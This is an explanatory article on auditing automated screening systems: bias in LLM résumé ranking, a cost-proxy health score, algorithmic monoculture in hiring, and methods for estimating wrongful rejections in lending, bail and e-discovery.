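The rank-biserial correlation has an advantage in a test that picks the top-ranked candidates from small pools, but it can also miss differences in selection rates. Suppose men and women have the same average score, but the men's scores are 20% more spread out. The rank-biserial correlation and the average gap are both zero. Yet if the employer takes the top 5%, 6.5% of men and only 3.5% of women are selected. An evaluator who knows the employer's cutoff should therefore calculate the selection rates at that cutoff and use other metrics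 only as a supplement.

Running many metrics also produces false alarms. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied nine metrics to a matching system. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within their limits, but two measures of ranking raised borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral résumés, which contained no demographic change. These résumés serve as a negative control, so a warning on them suggests that similar warnings elsewhere could be noise.

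### Does the software pick the better candidate?

Choosing applicants by lottery would treat every group equally but pass over most of the best applicants. To test for this kind of failure, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which one was designed to be better. They generated a résumé that met a job's requirements, then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding one to three preferred qualifications.

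When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% to 50%. When they differed by three qualifications, the figures rose to 98% to 99% for GPT-5 and 76% to 88% for Llama. The one-qualification test is more relevant because small differences are probably common near the cutoff of a competitive shortlist.

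The test allowed most models to declare no preference between a stronger and a weaker candidate, and for a typical model, 93% of errors were of this kind. The stronger candidate loses nothing if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but may lose the place if the software has to fill the shortlist by itself. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified people, White men were often selected least, which fits the direction of the bias in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

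Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but some newer ones also overlook missing qualifications. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé and asked four models to mark which requirements were met. The best model detected 87% of the removals and the worst 26%. If the software credits an applicant with a skill they lack, that applicant can take the place of someone who has it.

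### A health score that predicted cost

A score can also pass over a group because it predicts the wrong thing, and a paired audit may not detect this. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software did not use race as an input, so an auditor who changed only a patient's recorded race would have seen the same score.

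The researchers used outcome linkage instead. Their study, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, joined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital to their health records and compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anemia than White patients with equal scores.

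This happened because the developers had trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for need. By that standard, the scores looked fair. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 over the next year, and care for White patients cost $4,995. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because poverty, distrust and discrimination reduced the care they received. An evaluator who checked the predictions only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

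Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin are equally ill. The simulation uses patients' later health, which is not available when patients are being selected. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. These figures better indicate what changing the prediction target can achieve.

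Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

Later work has tried to fix such scores and to catch the problem earlier. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing the prediction target reduced the bias by 84%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects who gets help in the same case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing possible targets before anyone builds a full model, and tests it on 1,024 patients' records.

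Practice has changed unevenly. One of Maryland's care-management scores predicts avoidable hospital admissions, using official indicators, according to documentation from Hilltop (2026). But an article in HIT Consultant (2026) still recommends projected cost as "a practical proxy for clinical severity".

### Measuring who sees an advertisement

The hospital had a score for every patient, but people who never see a job advertisement have no score, so an auditor has to measure exposure from the advertiser's side. The auditor buys an advertisement, makes it available to both men and women, lets the platform decide who sees it, and reads the platform's report on the audience.

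Global Witness used this approach in its Facebook test. If equal numbers of men and women were eligible to see the mechanic vacancies, the 91% male audience means a woman's chance of seeing them was about a tenth of a man's, far below four-fifths.

When a job advertisement reaches mostly men, the cause may be that more men were online that day or that other advertisers paid more for women's attention. An auditor can narrow down the cause by running two advertisements at once, with the same budget and target audience, for jobs that need similar qualifications. Suppose men make up 65% of the people shown one company's advertisement for drivers and 45% of those shown another's. The number of men online was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. The platform must have treated the two advertisements differently, perhaps because its system learned from the users who clicked on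 them.

With this method, an auditor can compare only the groups that the platform reports, and can see the audience only for advertisements the auditor bought. Measuring exposure across all job advertisements would require the platform's own records.

### From test résumés to real employers

Test résumés are neater than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymized résumés from Reddit, the models' success at picking the better candidate fell by an average of nine percentage points. Paired audits also leave out much of what distinguishes groups in real life. Besides names, schools, addresses and career breaks can be clues to a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research finding that models can infer demographic identity from a résumé's prose even without names.

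*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real applications, with the names removed, instead of artificial résumés. Applicants had declared their own race, which the models did not see. The researchers counted applicants as selected if they scored at or above the median, then divided the selection rate of the least-selected racial group by that of the most-selected. The ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 for the general-purpose language models and was 0.96 for a product sold by Eightfold.ai. The researchers work for Eightfold.ai, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

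These low ratios are consistent with the small gaps in paired audits. With GPT-4o, the ratio of 0.77 compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants, the most-selected group, while Black applicants were selected at 96% of the rate of White applicants. Real applicants also differ in experience and education, so the ratios combine any bias in the model with differences in qualifications. A paired audit isolates the effect of the name but does not capture those differences.

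Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés in which education and experience vary between groups as they do in the US population. They estimated how much of the effect of gender or race on a model's score came through qualifications, how much came through names and addresses, and how much was left over. In six of 120 tests, opposing effects canceled out and left no clear overall difference. For example, a model might favor women directly while rewarding the longer work histories that men tend to have. Comparing selection rates only among qualified applicants would help, but someone still has to decide what counts as a qualification. Years of experience may be relevant to a job and still disadvantage people who took time off to raise children.

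The wording of a job posting can also affect candidates' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that "agentic" language in the posting lowered the scores of female candidates, while more communal language partly reversed the effect. Most of the effect came from explicit labels stating the candidate's group, which an ordinary résumé would not include. Still, an employer who audits a model with one posting cannot assume the result holds for another.

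Even a thorough audit of the model leaves out the rest of the employer's process. Suppose women are 90% as likely as men to see a job advertisement, those who apply are 90% as likely to pass the software, and those who pass are 90% as likely to get an interview from a recruiter. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule. But if men and women who see the advertisement apply at the same rate, a woman's overall chance of an interview is 73% of a man's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the process as a whole fails the rule.

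## What appears only when one person's rejections are joined up?

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer screens out 80% of them. If the employers judge independently, an applicant's chance of being screened out by all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 10.7%, so this happens to about 107 people. If all ten use the same score and cutoff, they screen out the same 800 people.

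An audit at any one employer gives the same result in both cases. It finds 200 people accepted and 800 rejected, and if men and women pass at equal rates, the employer also satisfies the four-fifths rule. The difference appears only when someone joins the ten sets of records by applicant. Researchers call it systemic rejection when every decision-maker a person applied to rejects them, and algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The second term is an analogy with farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

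### One vendor, 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) joined such records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3,372,132 people submitted 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each applicant had a unique ID, so the researchers could follow the same person across employers. About 84% of applicants applied only once, which left roughly 534,000 people whose rejections could be joined.

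The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 received a "do not recommend", which happened to 42% of applications on average. The researchers did not see the employers' final decisions, but they count a "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read.

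The researchers calculated how much systemic rejection there would be if decisions were independent. For each person, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied to. Someone who applied to one position that rejects 40% of applicants and another that rejects 50% would have a 20% chance of being rejected from both. The baseline is the average of these chances among people with the same number of applications.

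Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. If every position rejected between 42% and 50% of its applicants and the decisions were independent, roughly 3% to 6% of people would be rejected from all four and at most 0.1% from all ten. The share of people rejected everywhere exceeded the researchers' baseline at every number of applications. The widely quoted 4% is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere, so it is much less certain than the 10%, which is based on 35,712 people.

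Some of the excess could arise because people stop applying once they find a job, while those who keep failing apply again. People with many applications would then fail more often even if employers judged independently. A simulation avoids this problem. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run the stored game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. For each applicant, they then drew random sets of models from those linked, through shared applicants, to the models the person had actually applied to. The share of applicants who failed every model in their set fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

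Nobody in the simulation failed all 495 models, but the least successful applicant passed only 52. If that person applied to ten of the 495 at random, they would have about a one in three chance of failing all ten.

In rare cases the cause was a shared model, because 42 models served positions at more than one company and gave an applicant the same score at each. Far more often, different models scored the same stored game results. Pymetrics reused those results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at every client they applied to in that time.

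The study also found racial differences that pooling the positions had hidden. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of the positions tested failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants, even after correcting for multiple tests. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. Gender differences were much rarer, as 1.75% of positions failed the rule for women and 0.1% failed it for men.

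Bommasani and colleagues do not identify what caused the racial differences. They cite earlier research showing that a model can discriminate through features that stand in for race, but they had no independent measure of whether the scores predict job performance. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race. The figures are also for single positions, so they do not show that Black or Asian applicants were more likely to fail everywhere.

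### Agreement without shared error

The researchers checked their baseline against a field experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani's team treated résumés with the same name and other main traits as one applicant. The results were close to what they would be if companies decided independently. Of the applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard from neither company, against an expected 57.7%. Of those with twelve, 4.7% heard from none, against an expected 3.7%.

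Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive to centralized algorithmic screening. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten recruiters who each recognize a weak applicant will all reject that person, even if they share no software.

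The ten employers from the opening example show how large this effect can be. Suppose they judge independently, but each rejects strong applicants 65% of the time and weak applicants 95% of the time. If half of the applicants are strong and half are weak, each employer still rejects 80%. About 1% of the strong applicants and 60% of the weak ones are rejected by all ten, or 31% of applicants overall. That is nearly three times the 11% baseline, even though the employers share no algorithm and no error. An excess over the baseline therefore shows that employers agree about applicants, but not that they are wrong.

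### Shared mistakes where the right answer is known

In tasks with a known right answer, researchers can count shared mistakes directly. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) did this in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* for commercial systems that recognize speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. All eleven datasets showed more joint failures than independence would predict.

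One explanation for shared failures is that some recordings and images are harder than others. The team tested this with skin images for which a biopsy had settled the diagnosis. Where two dermatologists were both right, two AI models failed together as often as they would if their failures were independent, but where both dermatologists were wrong, the models failed together more often than that. Difficulty explains part of the pattern, but all the facial-expression systems also failed on some images that human annotators had found easy to agree on. The two dermatologists' results were even more alike than the two models', so replacing software with people does not guarantee an independent second opinion.

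The speech, face and text systems date from 2020 to 2022, so their error rates are weak evidence about current products. The same is true of the finding that when one system improved, only 10% of its improvements were on cases the other two had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible improvements. But the main result, that different systems share failures, also holds for newer models.

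*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An employer that switches to a better model from another company may therefore get much the same judgment.

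The team also had 20 models rate résumés for jobs, and rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. Two typical models from different companies deviated from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because a mistake in a human rating shifts both models' deviations by the same amount. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen its quarter at random. Kim and colleagues note that some of this exclusion may be reasonable, since some résumés were poor fits for the job.

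### Separating qualifications from bias

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations. The researchers tested ten open models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two synthetic applicants for the same vacancy, across 76 occupations. As in a paired audit, the researchers changed only one applicant's name and graduation year, to signal a different race, gender or age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Ten fair coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 1% of the time.

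The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the original models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from agreement unrelated to demographic details. The average correlation between two models rose by 0.38 for this agreement and by 0.09 for demographic bias. The post-trained models' choices also depended more on qualifications, so part of the increase probably reflects better judgment. But the measured qualifications explained only 16.5% of the variation in those choices, so shared quirks could explain much of the rest.

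The evidence of a shared bias is clearer for age. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. Qualifications cannot explain the gap because they were identical, but an employer could argue that an earlier graduation year indicates something about an applicant besides age.

A similar test of the pymetrics results would need an independent measure of ability, such as job performance or ratings by people who had not seen the scores. Performance records exist only for people who were hired, so they leave out the applicants whom every employer rejected. An easier test would let those applicants play the games again. If many of them passed the second time, their first results were partly noise, which the shared record had spread to every employer. If they failed again, the score would at least be stable, though it might still measure something irrelevant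 to the job.

### The number of jobs stays the same

The figures of 107 and 800 count people rejected at screening by all ten employers, not people left without jobs. If each employer has ten vacancies and fills them all, 100 of the 1,000 applicants get a job either way. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that with a fixed number of vacancies, a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many.

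In one model of hiring, each employer sees an applicant's true value plus some random error. If many employers make independent errors, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, because a strong applicant needs only one employer to score them highly. If the employers all use the same algorithm, they share its errors, so one mistakenly low score can shut a strong applicant out of every job. Applicants the algorithm scores highly get offers from every employer and can take the job they like best.

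Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that systemic exclusion is not a good reason to oppose monoculture. They add that bias in a single algorithm may be easier to find and remove than bias spread across many. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman disagree. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), they think excluding the same people at scale is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

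The argument from a fixed number of jobs also depends on scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if employers hired everyone above a fixed score, independent algorithms would get more people hired. They reasonably reject this as a description of the job market, but it fits medical warnings well. Telling one person with sepsis to go to hospital does not use up another person's warning, so if every chatbot misses the same patients, more people go without help than if their misses were independent.

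### When a shared algorithm helps applicants

When firms share a hiring algorithm, they can make worse hires overall even if the algorithm is better than each recruiter it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that hire one person each. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's next choice, whereas a separate recruiter would assess the remaining candidates independently.

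Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. The figures below use the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors in the paper. In this model, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| | Two separate recruiters | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the best candidate first | 57.1% | 59.8% |
| Neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.7% |
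| Average combined value of the two hires | 12.41 | 12.36 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and together make slightly worse hires than they would with the two recruiters. This happens only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, sharing the algorithm leads to better hires. With many firms, as in Peng and Garg's model, independent judgment has a much larger advantage. But *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that in its model of a hiring market, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

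Simulations by Kim and colleagues also suggest that the accuracy of models can matter more than their variety. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. Among the markets that used language models, hiring was worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model.

A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications. In the same simulations, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

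Having recruiters judge applicants independently helps applicants only if the recruiters make different mistakes. In the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, companies contacted Black applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than White applicants on average, but the gap varied widely between companies, so a Black applicant rejected by one company could still find a fairer one. A shared algorithm would help most Black applicants if it were less biased than the average company, but otherwise they would have no fairer employer to try.

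## What can be learned about people a system turned away?

Suppose a lender accepts 6,000 of 10,000 loan applicants, and 95% of those accepted repay. The lender doesn't find out how many of the other 4,000 would have repaid, because it never lent to them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the data contain outcomes ("labels") only for people whom the system or a decision-maker selected. If every lender refuses the same person, as in systemic rejection, no lender has a repayment record for that person.

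Employers have the same problem with job performance. Verification bias is an older medical term for a version of this problem. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test for the disease, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes running into this problem at a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. When the software would have refused someone whom human loan officers had accepted, D'Amour could check whether that borrower had defaulted. When the software would have accepted someone the officers had refused, there was no loan to check. D'Amour also points out that bad loans cost the lender money, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt applicants, so a lender can be happy with a system that wrongly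 refuses many of them.

### Why the accepted cases reveal so little

The 95% repayment rate is compatible with any number of wrongful refusals (here, refusals of people who would have repaid) from none to 4,000. The lender's accounts would look the same whether there were 300, meaning it accepted 95% of the applicants who would have repaid, or 2,800, meaning it accepted only 67% of them.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove a general version of this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. If a method uses outcomes only from accepted cases, and its upper limit on misses must hold whatever the truth is, that limit has to allow for the possibility that every rejected case was a miss. As with the two towns with identical transcripts, the accepted cases would look the same whether or not the rejected ones were misses.

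An analyst can get a single estimate by assuming that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same income and credit history. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work: every type of applicant must have some chance of acceptance, and the decision-maker must not have relied on relevant information missing from the data. The second condition probably fails when loan officers interview applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a lending algorithm's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

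Retraining can reinforce mistaken rejections. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of applicant, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on those results makes the model as confident as its settings allow, even though they contain no evidence about the type it rejects.

### Accepting a few people at random

The lender can get that evidence by accepting a small random share of the people below its cut-off. Suppose it lends to 5% of the 4,000, or 200 people, and 140 repay. That 70% repayment rate implies about 2,800 wrongful refusals among the 4,000. The 95% interval is about 63% to 76%, or roughly 2,500 to 3,000 people.

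Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants requires few assumptions, but the sample has to be random in practice. If loan officers quietly drop the selected applicants they distrust, the estimated repayment rate will be too high. The borrowers also need the usual terms. A smaller loan would limit the loss from a default, but it would also be easier to repay, so the result would not apply to ordinary loans.

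If each repaid loan earns $100 and each default loses $800, the 200 loans cost the lender $34,000. A loan is then profitable only if the borrower has at least an 89% chance of repaying, so the lender may have been right, on business grounds, to refuse most of the 2,800. The experiment is more useful for finding groups below the cut-off who repay more than 89% of the time, although 200 loans are too few to examine many groups.

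Whether random exceptions are ethical depends on what people receive and who bears the risk. An extra interview does a low-scoring job applicant little harm, though it may take a place from someone else if the number of interviews is fixed. Giving a blood test to a few patients whom a chatbot would tell to rest costs money and may cause false alarms, but the other patients get the same care as before. A loan is riskier because a borrower who defaults ends up with debts and a damaged credit record. Releasing defendants at random would put other people in danger without their consent, which is a good reason not to do it when the feared offense is violent.

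A loan cut-off separates nearly identical applicants, using a score whose wrongful refusals nobody has counted. Random exceptions also treat similar applicants differently, which someone could call unfair, but without exceptions those errors keep harming refused applicants. This argument for exceptions is persuasive when an exception is likely to help the person who gets it and the organization intends to change its cut-off if the results show that it should. Otherwise, people take a risk for an experiment that cannot benefit anyone like them.

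### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more defendants before trial than others do. As a result, defendants are sometimes released by chance when another judge would have detained them.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 800 |
| Released, no trouble before trial | 805 | 720 |
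| Released, reoffended or missed court | 95 | 80 |

Because the assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released. The lenient judge released 85 more of them, so the strict judge must have jailed about 85 more, though we don't know how many of them each judge jailed in total.

D'Amour writes that Ben-Michael and colleagues have proved that the same calculation works in a randomized trial comparing human decisions made with and without AI advice. The calculation assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the decision they received, not on how the decision-maker reached it or on what happened to other people.

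*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences between decision-makers to test an algorithm, a method it calls contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are on record. The algorithm ranks them by risk and "jails" the riskiest 100, leaving 800 released. If 60 of those 800 cause trouble, compared with 80 of the 800 the strict judge released, the algorithm did better at the same release rate. The method works even if the judges used information that the records lack. But the algorithm can only tighten the lenient judge's decisions, so the analyst learns nothing about the 100 people that judge jailed.

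Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In one of their simulations, an algorithm jailed up to 41.9% fewer defendants without an increase in crime. A simulation like this needs assumptions about people whom even lenient judges jail, so the figure is less certain than a direct comparison between judges. In later research on the same city, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

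These comparisons require many cases and decision-makers who differ in how lenient they are. If one algorithm with one cut-off replaces all the judges or loan officers, there is no lenient decision-maker left to compare with, and the organization loses a ready source of evidence about its mistakes.

### Using a record that somebody else keeps

An organization that turns people away can sometimes use another institution's records to learn what happened to them, as screening programs use cancer registries to learn about interval cancers. Those records have to cover both refused and accepted people and measure the harm in question.

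Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care, which depends partly on the child-welfare agency's decisions. If the agency does not investigate a report, it may never find out that the child was in danger. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (2020), Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues therefore linked the scores of 47,305 children to records from a Pittsburgh children's hospital.

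| Reason for hospital visit | Highest-risk 5%, per 100 children | Lowest-risk 50%, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

As a negative control, the researchers also checked hospital visits for cancer and found no link to the score. The score therefore seems to reflect real danger, not just which families the agency tends to separate.

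The study compares children by score, not by the agency's decision, so it does not count children whom the agency wrongly left alone. The bottom half has a low rate of abuse injuries but many more children. If the two groups contained exactly 5% and 50% of the children, each had roughly 50 with an abuse injury. An agency that acted only on the highest scores would then miss about as many of these children in the bottom half as it found at the top.

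The hospital data have gaps too. They come from one hospital and include only the abuse that doctors recognized. They run from 2002 to 2015, while the referrals date from 2010 to 2016, so some injuries may have come before the score.

### Reporting a range

If none of these remedies is possible, the lender can report the lowest and highest values that fit its data for the share of creditworthy applicants it accepted, meaning those who would repay. If none of the 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid, that share is 100%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 5,700 of 9,700, or 59%. This range is wide, but it is correct without any assumption about the people refused.

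The range can be much narrower when a lender is deciding whether to replace its current system. Suppose new software would accept 500 of the 4,000 people whom loan officers refused. D'Amour explains that only these 500 make the comparison uncertain. The lender already has outcomes for people the officers accepted, and both systems would refuse the rest. Accepting the 500 would therefore add between 0 and 500 defaults. If the lender has randomly assigned applicants to two lending policies, combining the results from both can narrow the range further than comparing the software with the more lenient policy alone.

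Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses standard measures for patients with a clear outcome and experts' guesses for the rest. The experts may make the same mistakes that led to the original decisions, so it makes sense to keep the two sets of results separate.

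### Sampling the discard pile

Rejected documents are easier to check than rejected people, because a reviewer can go back and read them. In US lawsuits, each side has to search its files for documents relevant to the case, and lawyers use software to narrow down what they read. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, so the results they could see looked good.

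To measure what a search missed, a reviewer can read a random sample of the discarded documents, which lawyers call the null set. Suppose the software discards 100,000 documents, and a reviewer reads 1,500 of them and finds nothing relevant. If 0.2% of the discarded documents were relevant, the chance of drawing 1,500 irrelevant ones would be 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit on the relevant share is therefore about 0.2%, or 200 missed documents. The usual shortcut for finding this limit, the rule of three, is to divide three by the sample size.

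Better sampling cannot reduce the work by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum amount of reading for any method whose guarantee holds regardless of where the relevant documents are. To show with 95% confidence that there are fewer than 200 misses in this pile, and to succeed 95% of the time when there are none, a reviewer needs to read at least 450 discarded documents on average. Reading the accepted documents does not lower this number. A reviewer who uses the sample to improve the software needs a new sample to show that the improved version works.

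Whether 200 misses is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the software kept. It found at least 96% of the relevant documents if it kept 5,000, but may have found only 20% if it kept 50. The range of possible results can be wide. In an example from *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, by ACEDS, an association of legal-document specialists, three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 imply that the search missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents and found between 83% and 99% of the total.

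Lawyers sometimes disagree about whether to check the documents a search did not return, known as the null set. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the null set. The defendants proposed to talk if the plaintiffs had reason to think something was missing, which would have required the plaintiffs to suspect a gap in files they could not see.

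Sampling only the null set can also make a search look too good, according to ACEDS, because human reviewers wrongly reject some documents that the software passes on to them. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* describes how the protocol in a lawsuit over chicken prices dealt with this. An expert judged a mix of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 they had not read, without knowing which group each document came from.

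### Discard piles left by language models

Law firms have begun to use this kind of sampling to test language models. In a 2026 case study by the firm Redgrave, a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and an older machine-learning process found 64%, based on an expert's review of 1,000 randomly chosen documents. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, show that the comparison was uneven, because the 64% included only documents that junior lawyers had also approved. When that review was applied to both systems, the AI tool found about 60% and the older process 64%. Without it, they found 88% and 97%, though the older process selected about three-quarters of all the documents to reach 97%. The correction is sound, although Cormack and Grossman are not neutral, because they developed a competing method.

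The expert's judgment is a weak point in any such test. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers considered relevant. A "missed" document may therefore be one on which two competent people disagree.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for harm to pregnant women and fetuses in Texas police reports of car crashes. A keyword filter selected 6,840 reports for a model to read. The model also searched reports that the filter had rejected and flagged 45. From these results, the study estimates that the filter missed about 148 cases. That estimate would not include cases that the model also failed to recognize.

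Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest a similar audit for language models that search a collection of documents before answering. A reviewer would sample passages that the search did not retrieve and check whether they contained evidence needed for the answer. They describe the design but do not test it on a real system.

An employer could have recruiters read 1,500 rejected résumés in the same way. The recruiters would find qualified applicants the software passed over, but they would not learn whether those applicants would have done the job well. Sampling works only if the reviewer can recognize a miss from the item itself, so rereading the advice to rest would not identify the ten people with sepsis.

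### Estimating misses from two detectors

Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors in a batch of decisions, another finds 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors that the first one found. If that reviewer also caught half of all the errors, the 50 on the second list imply a total of about 100. Together the reviewers found 80 different errors (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 escaped both. In general,

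total ≈ (number found by the first × number found by the second) ÷ number found by both

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) attributes this version to the mathematician George Pólya, who applied it to two proofreaders. Biologists have long used the same formula to count wild animals, by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the classic method: the set of cases stays the same between the two counts, every case is equally easy to catch, the two detectors work independently, and nobody misidentifies a case. In the English study of missed diagnoses, reviewers reported things that may not have been errors. The formula gives a total of 412 misses when applied to the two reviewers' lists, but after discussion the reviewers agreed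 on only 89.

If both detectors overlook the same cases, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 errors and two similar AI models each find 50, of which 48 are the same. The formula gives a total of about 52, which is how many different errors the models found, so the evaluator would conclude that they missed none when they missed 48.

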